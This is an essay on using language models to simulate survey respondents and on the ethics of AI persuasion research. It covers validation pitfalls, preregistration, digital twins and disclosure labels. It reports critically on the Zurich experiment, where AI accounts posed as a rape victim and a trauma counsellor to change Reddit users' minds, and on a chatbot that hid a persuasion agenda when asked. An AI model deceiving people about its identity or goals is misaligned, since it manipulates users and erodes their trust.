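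Comparing a simulated effect with a human one seems like the obvious check, but a match may prove little. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, point out that when a message barely affects people, a program that always predicts "no effect" will match too. Researchers often count a simulation as matching if, after allowing for sampling error, its effect is within a set margin of the human one. Always predicting zero passes this test whenever

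size of the human effect + 1.645 × its standard error < margin

In one experiment, researchers told Americans that 79% of the public think people should try to fight global warming. This changed their intentions to speak out by 0.007 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the effect gives 0.053, which is within the margin of 0.10 that Shao and colleagues had set. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the test, but so did two models that predicted an effect in the wrong direction.

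The message did change what people believed about others' views, by 0.351 standard deviations. Sonnet's simulated people changed theirs by 0.065, less than a fifth as much. A campaign that looked only at intentions would have concluded that the simulation worked. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise this comparison after seeing the data, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Studies usually find that models exaggerate effects, but this simulation understated one, so researchers can't correct for the error by shrinking every simulated effect.

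Shao and colleagues applied the same check to GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments in which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.85. GPT-4 matched 58 of 156 human effects within 0.20 standard deviations, but always predicting zero would have matched 42 of those 58. The other 16 are the evidence that GPT-4 predicted something, because a simulation that ignored the messages would be expected to match only one or two of them by luck.

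### What researchers should do and report

These findings imply, first, that researchers should claim only what their validation supports. A pollster who says a question is worth asking needs evidence that the simulation has ranked similar questions correctly. A pollster who reports that 56% of a city supports a rent cap needs to have interviewed a sample of its residents, and reporting a gap between tenants and homeowners requires enough interviews with both. Anyone who says a leaflet changes minds needs to compare real people who read it with real people who did not.

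Researchers should also *fix their choices in advance* through preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. This became common in psychology after many well-known findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro's template for experiments on models covers the exact model version, the full wording of the prompts, the settings, the rules for handling refusals, and how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand.

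Vaccaro rejects the objection that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. The expense of human studies used to limit how many versions anyone could try, so Vaccaro argues that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary. A more serious objection is that researchers can run every version first and then register the one that worked. The template asks them to declare that they haven't, but they can lie.

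Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a rule that is harder to cheat. The researcher registers the whole procedure, then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so the prompt can't be tuned to that model in advance. They tested this on tasks where the right answer was "no effect", such as finding AI-written text in scientific reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Prompts or settings that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next about 73% of the time.

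These tasks involved labelling text, not simulating people, and about a quarter of the false effects survived. The rule would protect less against errors that most models share. If the models all exaggerate how much tenants and homeowners disagree, the next model probably will too. Bafna and colleagues' approach covers this case, because they registered predictions about answers that people hadn't given yet.

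Researchers should report every configuration they ran. Cummins recommends a specification curve, a chart of the result under each reasonable combination of choices, so that readers can see whether the published figure is typical. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) likewise treats a simulated answer as interpretable only together with the model, persona and wording that produced it. Publishing the code for the final version isn't enough, because it lets others repeat the result but doesn't show them the earlier attempts.

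A researcher who wants to use the best configuration can choose it using half of the human data and test it on the other half. When Cummins did this with the 85 people, the chosen configuration closely matched the human correlation in the first half (0.169 against 0.165) but failed in the second (−0.02 against 0.357). With the 500 survey respondents, the chosen configuration scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. The procedure can work, but it needs a lot of human data, and Cummins asks why a researcher with that much time and effort available would not simply survey people.

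Finally, researchers should *archive what they used*. Naming "GPT-4" is not enough, because companies release several versions under one name and may change a model's behaviour without changing the version number. Vaccaro therefore encourages researchers to save every prompt and answer. Researchers who use a publicly downloadable model can also record the exact file. Others can then check the analysis even after the company has withdrawn the model.

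### The defenders' reply

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept most of these criticisms but think researchers can overcome them. They group the problems under five headings. Simulated answers vary too little (*diversity*), are less accurate for some groups (*bias*) and are skewed towards pleasing the user (*sycophancy*). Models may also reach human-like answers by processes unlike human ones (*alienness*), and may fail in unfamiliar situations (*generalisation*).

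They mainly argue that most studies have used only a few of the available methods, so poor results show the limits of simple prompts more than of simulation. They recommend using interviews instead of lists of traits, and training models further on social science data. They also suggest asking a model to predict what people will say, as an expert would, instead of telling it to be one of them. This could reduce sycophancy and might also reduce user drift, since the model would no longer have to invent a person who fits the message.

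Anthis and colleagues consider simulations ready now for *pilot studies*, which look for faults in a planned study and estimate the size of its effects, and for *exploratory studies*, which generate ideas. False positives do less harm there, because the study that follows will have human participants. They consider it more ambitious to use simulations to repeat earlier experiments or to check how much a result depends on the researcher's choices. Complete studies without human participants would come last, for instance to test a national policy that nobody could try on a real country.

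Bafna and colleagues' results support using simulations in pilots, at least for choosing questions. Simulations seem less ready for estimating the size of effects, because models have exaggerated many effects and Sonnet 5.5 greatly understated one. It is reasonable to hope that progress in AI will solve the remaining problems, but newer models did no better in Cummins's tests, and more capable ones may drift more.

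Anthis and colleagues also called for researchers to preregister simulated predictions alongside forecasts by human experts. The comparison matters because people can guess many results too. GPT-4 scored 91% and ordinary people 84% on an adjusted measure of correlation with the results of the 70 experiments. As Anthis and colleagues note, the study didn't report how well GPT-4 did on the results that people found hard to predict, the ones scientists would most want to simulate.

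## What do researchers owe the people they simulate, study and inform?

Correcting a simulation with 500 interviews makes its results more accurate, but the people interviewed may not have agreed to what researchers then do with their answers. Researchers also have to decide what they may do to people in an experiment and what they must tell those who read the results.

The usual rules come from research on living participants. Under the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles that American ethics boards still use, researchers should respect people's right to decide for themselves, do as little harm as possible, and share the benefits and burdens of research fairly. The US federal rules protect human subjects, meaning people about whom a researcher obtains data by interacting or intervening with them, or obtains identifiable private information. This summary of the rules comes from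 *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body of American pollsters.

### Who has to agree to a simulation?

A silicon sample usually falls outside this definition. A pollster who asks a model how a 52-year-old woman in Ohio would answer has not spoken to anyone or obtained anyone's private records, so an ethics board may have nothing to review. Lin argues that this overlooks people who have a stake. The people who wrote the model's training text wrote it for other purposes and never agreed to this one. A researcher who tells a model to answer as a member of some group also implies that the model can represent that group, so its errors may harm people who had no part in the study.

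Individual consent can't solve this problem. Nobody can give permission on behalf of every middle-aged woman in Ohio, and journalists and novelists routinely describe groups without asking. Lin proposes that institutions review whether a simulation suits the question and the population, what checks with human participants it needs, how the researchers will describe their findings, and whether the work could harm the group. For marginalised groups, Lin wants members to help design the prompts, interpret the answers and decide where simulation should stop. That is sensible for simulations of blind customers or trauma survivors, but it would be a bad general rule, because a researcher who simulates members of a violent movement to study how it recruits should not need the movement's approval.

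A digital twin built from interviews is different, because researchers have to talk to the person, which makes her a human subject. Rothschild and colleagues warn that AI tools can infer sensitive traits, re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data and generate information that participants never provided. She may remain a human subject after the interviews, because the federal rules also cover research that generates identifiable private information, which seems to include a twin's predictions about a known person. But the rules protect only the living, they generally don't treat public posts as private, and companies that take no federal research money can usually ignore them. Such a company could build a twin from someone's public posts without asking her, unless a privacy law prohibited it.

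Suppose a university team interviews a tenant about her life for two hours and uses the interview to build a language model twin of her. Two years later, a landlords' association asks the twin how large a rent increase she would accept before moving out. She has never heard the question, and the answer could cost her money.

Her consent to the interview doesn't cover this use. Biobanks, which store donated tissue, face a similar problem because donors can't foresee every later study. Many ask for broad consent, in which donors accept future research as long as a committee reviews it. Researchers could do the same for twins and let people exclude topics such as health or immigration status. Unlike a tissue sample, though, a twin answers questions in the person's name, so the consent form should explain that the twin will answer questions she hasn't seen and will sometimes be wrong. The form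 should also ask separately about commercial use, because someone who is happy to help a scientist for a small fee may not want to help a company set her rent.

Whether the tenant can withdraw depends on how her digital twin works. If a program inserts her transcript into the prompt with each question, deleting the transcript ends the twin. If the researchers have trained a model on the transcript, traces of it remain in the model and are hard to remove. In either case, results that the researchers have already published stay public. The tenant may also have talked about her brother's debts, and he hasn't consented to the use of that information.

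Researchers need separate permission to infer sensitive facts about participants, even if the twins are fairly accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants have had a certain illness, and the twins are right 90% of the time for both those who have had it and those who haven't. They correctly identify 45 of the 50 but wrongly identify 95 of the other 950, so only about a third of the 140 people identified (45/140) have had the illness. These inferences expose private medical information about 45 people and give another 95 a false medical history.

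Park and colleagues, who built twins of about 1,000 Americans from interviews, addressed some of these risks by limiting access. They planned open access to combined answers on a fixed set of tasks, but researchers who want individual twins' answers to new questions must go through a review. Fixing the tasks matters because combined answers can reveal individual ones. If 12 of 20 twins support a rent cap, and only 11 do when a user leaves out one woman's twin, the user knows that her twin supports it.

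A conscientious reviewer would turn away the landlords' association. But under this arrangement the reviewers decide which questions are acceptable, and the tenant may never find out how her twin answered. A stronger system would regularly send participants a list of the questions their twins had answered and give them an easy way to object or leave.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

People exposed to persuasion by AI have more at stake than people whom a model simulates, because the researchers are trying to change their minds. The best-known dispute about such research concerns r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

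In April 2024 a team at the University of Zurich asked its faculty's ethics committee to review a project of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. One study would use chatbots in online forums, and the committee considered it "exceptionally challenging", according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding. The team posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum that banned them, without telling the members or the moderators.

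The team's accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. According to the researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the models saw only the post. For a personalised one, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model that the team had trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each reply, the program produced 16 drafts, a model chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes.

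In an experiment that posted AI-generated comments on Reddit, a researcher read every comment before it appeared to make sure it wasn't harmful. According to the moderators' announcement, reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The check evidently didn't screen out false claims about who was writing.

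| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The gap between the AI and human comments is large but hard to interpret. The researchers left out posts that were later deleted, leaving 478 of the 1,061. The human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who put little effort into it. And someone who says she survived a rape is offering testimony as well as an argument, so readers may have awarded some deltas for invented experiences. Guessing the posters' personal traits, one of the most intrusive parts of the study, brought no clear gain over the generic replies.

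The team told the moderators about the study only after it had finished posting. The moderators informed the forum on 26 April 2025. They complained that the team had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the ethics committee again. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers replied that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They also argued that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", in a statement quoted in a press report that the AI Incident Database reprinted.

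The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the project had produced important insights at minimal risk. The moderators feared that publication would encourage more such experiments, according to The Decoder, which puts the number of AI comments at 1,783. Reddit removed the accounts and announced "formal legal demands". According to Swissinfo, the researchers stayed anonymous for fear of reprisals. They apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The forum's members had been deceived for a study that gave science little more than a short summary.

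No user said they suspected that AI was writing the comments, which the researchers took as a warning about bots. But Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the team came forward. The study is therefore better evidence that readers miss AI-written comments than that platforms miss them.

### When may researchers hide an experiment?

One argument for hiding such a study from its participants is realism. Most persuasion experiments pay people who know that researchers are observing them, and these people may respond differently from someone reading a forum at home. The Zurich team also argued that platforms need to know how persuasive AI can be, since malicious users won't ask for permission. The people who wrote the posts had also asked for counterarguments.

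Some hidden experiments are widely accepted. Economists measure discrimination by sending employers job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and asking employers for consent first would ruin the test. But employers have a legal duty not to discriminate and no good claim to keep a breach of it secret. The people on r/changemyview had no comparable duty for researchers to check.

American rules on consent did not govern the Zurich study, but they offer a useful test. An ethics board may waive consent if the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also inform people afterwards. A reply about teachers' pay plausibly poses minimal risk, but this is much less plausible when a rape survivor confides in an account that falsely claims to share her experience.

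It is also doubtful that consent was impracticable. The moderators said they would have declined if the team had asked, but consent isn't impracticable in the relevant sense just because the people responsible for a community would refuse it. The moderators don't speak for every member, but they enforce the rules under which members take part, and those rules gave members reason to expect that they would be arguing with people.

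The harm also extends beyond those who received an AI reply. Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Someone who spends an hour answering a stranger does so partly because she thinks the stranger is real. The team put that trust at risk for all the forum's members.

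The researchers had other options. The moderators say they gladly help researchers who approach them first, and they point out that OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. One reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested using the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea of consent to a type of secret. Members could agree that an AI might write some of the replies they receive at some point in the next two years, without learning which. If one in five people who post agreed and posting continued at the same rate, a study that took four months would take twenty, and the volunteers might be unusually open-minded.

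Velez and colleagues used this kind of general consent in their field experiment on stealth persuasion:

| | r/changemyview | Chatbot with a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Did people know they were in a study? | No | Yes |
| Did they expect persuasion? | Yes, but from people | The consent form said they might encounter it |
| What did the researchers hide? | The experiment, the AI and the speakers' false identities | The topic, the side and who received the instruction |
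| What personal material did they use? | Traits guessed from old posts | Conversations on the platform and instructions brought from other chatbots |
| What did ethics reviewers decide? | The committee raised concerns and gave non-binding advice | Two universities judged the study exempt from full review |

Velez and colleagues also built a system that alerted them to sensitive or unsafe conversations so that they could respond. The chatbot argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519, depending mostly on their existing views, so the study did not push the whole group towards one side. Participants knew about the study, but they used the chatbot for eight weeks in conditions close to ordinary life. This weakens the claim that realistic research on persuasion has to be secret, but doesn't refute it, because people who sign up for a chatbot are in a different position from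 people arguing with strangers on a forum.

This study also involved some deception. The researchers headed the hidden instruction "Private confidential goals", and in a simulated test one of the models kept its instructions confidential when asked. A participant who asked the chatbot whether it had an agenda might have got a misleading answer. Velez and colleagues do not mention a debriefing in their ethics statement. Rothschild and colleagues accept that researchers may delay disclosure until a debriefing if the risks are minimal and the researchers document their reasons and don't deceive participants about material harms. In a good debriefing, researchers would tell participants which side the chatbot had argued and give them the case for the other. This would take little effort and let people reconsider an opinion that they may not know anyone tried to change.

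Covert research on persuasion could be acceptable if a community had agreed to it in general terms, the arguments were true and the researchers explained everything afterwards. Inventing a rape survivor would be wrong even then, unless members had specifically agreed to false testimony, which few would do.

### What readers and clients need to know

Rothschild and colleagues propose a minimum standard of disclosure that researchers can meet in a few sentences. Researchers who use AI as an interviewer, respondent or analyst should explain what it did, whether and how people checked its work, and how many human respondents took part. They don't have to mention using it to draft questions or write up results, since readers can judge a question or a report for themselves.

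Under the standard, researchers also should not call simulated respondents "participants" or describe simulated results as a "poll" or "survey", because these words imply that most of the data came from people. The title of Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* would break this rule. As of May 2026, AAPOR's members had yet to vote on whether to add the minimum requirements to the association's code.

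For work that others may want to reproduce, Rothschild and colleagues recommend disclosing the model's version, the dates of use, the prompts and settings, any extra training and any known biases. They urge journals to make this disclosure a condition of publication. Many researchers use AI through a survey company's software and can't see these details. They should state what they don't know and why. ESOMAR, an international association of market researchers, publishes 20 questions for clients to ask companies that sell AI-based services. The list helps clients who can judge the answers, but not people who read the results in a newspaper.

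Journals can also influence how researchers treat people. In 2014 *PNAS* published an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users to test whether emotions spread. The editors later attached an expression of concern about consent and the chance to opt out. The experiment was already over by then, so a journal's rules protect people mainly if researchers know before they start that breaking them will prevent publication. Ethics boards can act earlier, but their advice achieves little if researchers may disregard it, as the Zurich case shows. Rothschild and colleagues cite the sociologist Matthew Salganik's view that a board's approval should be the minimum for ethical conduct.

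The AAPOR report includes an example label for simulated results, which is useful but could be clearer. The label opens by reporting 500 synthetic responses, although the report advises against counting them. The number looks like a sample size but is almost no guide to accuracy. The label also doesn't include a direct statement that no people answered, and it provides the evidence of accuracy only through a link. Its warning that synthetic responses can't produce a margin of error is right unless the researchers have calibrated the simulation with human answers.

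A better label would put the most important fact first and give the size of past errors. For an imaginary simulation of a city's views on rent, it might read:

> This is a computer prediction, not a poll. No residents answered these questions, and we have not since checked the prediction with them. On 3 November 2026, Example Research used a language model to predict how adults in the city would answer, based on age, income, housing and party figures from a 2025 survey. The model predicts that 62% would support a rent cap. On ten earlier questions that residents did answer, the same method was wrong by 7 percentage points on average and by 16 at worst. Its errors were larger for tenants, so we give no separate figure for them. The City Landlords' Association paid for the work. The model version, the prompts and the results of every run are on our website.

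Each sentence prevents a particular mistake. A reader who knows the average error won't treat 62% as a safe majority when the city might be almost evenly split. Knowing who paid lets a reader ask why the client chose these questions. Publishing every run makes cherry-picking results harder to hide.

Journalists can also drop the label when they repeat a simulated figure, as Axios did when its second article on maternal mortality gave one without describing the method. A note at the end of a report is therefore not enough. The researcher should write "a model predicts that 62% would support a cap" in the headline and the press release, so that a journalist who copies one sentence also copies the warning. Companies that sell simulations owe their clients the same candour about what the product can't do, even when it costs them a sale.

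### Can simulation replace harmful experiments?

Simulation has an ethical advantage because a simulated participant can't suffer from an upsetting question or feel betrayed by a false identity. If the Zurich team could have learned the same things from a simulation, it would have had no excuse for using the forum's members. Lin suggests using simulation to study extreme situations or sensitive topics when ethical limits rule out studying them with people.

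One of Lin's examples is PATIENT-Ψ, a system that simulates patients so that trainee therapists can practise without putting real patients at risk. Its developers evaluated it using the trainees' skills and confidence and experts' judgements. They could do this because they wanted to affect the trainees, who were available to study. A researcher who used the same simulated patients to predict how real patients would react to a new therapy would need evidence from real patients.

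That evidence is hardest to get when simulation would spare people the most harm. To check a simulation of a harmful experiment directly, researchers need human results from the same experiment. They may not need the simulation if they can get those results ethically, and otherwise they have no direct way to know whether it is right.

Researchers could look for older results. In a 1960s study that few ethics boards would allow today, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* includes a simulated version. But with an experiment this famous, there is a serious risk that the model learned the results in training. In experiments that depend on deception, a model that has read about the trick may also respond differently from someone who falls for it.

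Researchers could also test the simulation on a milder version of the experiment and assume that it stays accurate as the distress increases, but that assumption may fail at the levels of distress they want to study. People might shrug off three hostile messages and break down after thirty, so accuracy on three would not show that the simulation was accurate on thirty. Researchers could instead compare the simulation with people who have already lived through something similar, such as losing their home, and who agree to talk about it. This avoids causing new harm, but those who agree may have coped better than those who refuse.

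Lin goes further, arguing that language alone can't meaningfully simulate the subjective side of pain, embodied emotion or responses to trauma. That claim may be too strong if the aim is only to predict questionnaire answers, because many people have described their pain in words. But it is a good reason to doubt simulations meant to show how much an experience hurts or how it will affect someone a year later.

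An unverified simulation can still help an ethics board, as long as the board uses it only as a reason to be more careful. If simulated participants describe a planned question as humiliating, the researchers have a reason to rewrite it before anyone sees it, and they lose only an afternoon if the concern was unfounded. If no simulated participant shows distress, the board should give that no weight, because the people most likely to be hurt may be the ones the model imitates worst.
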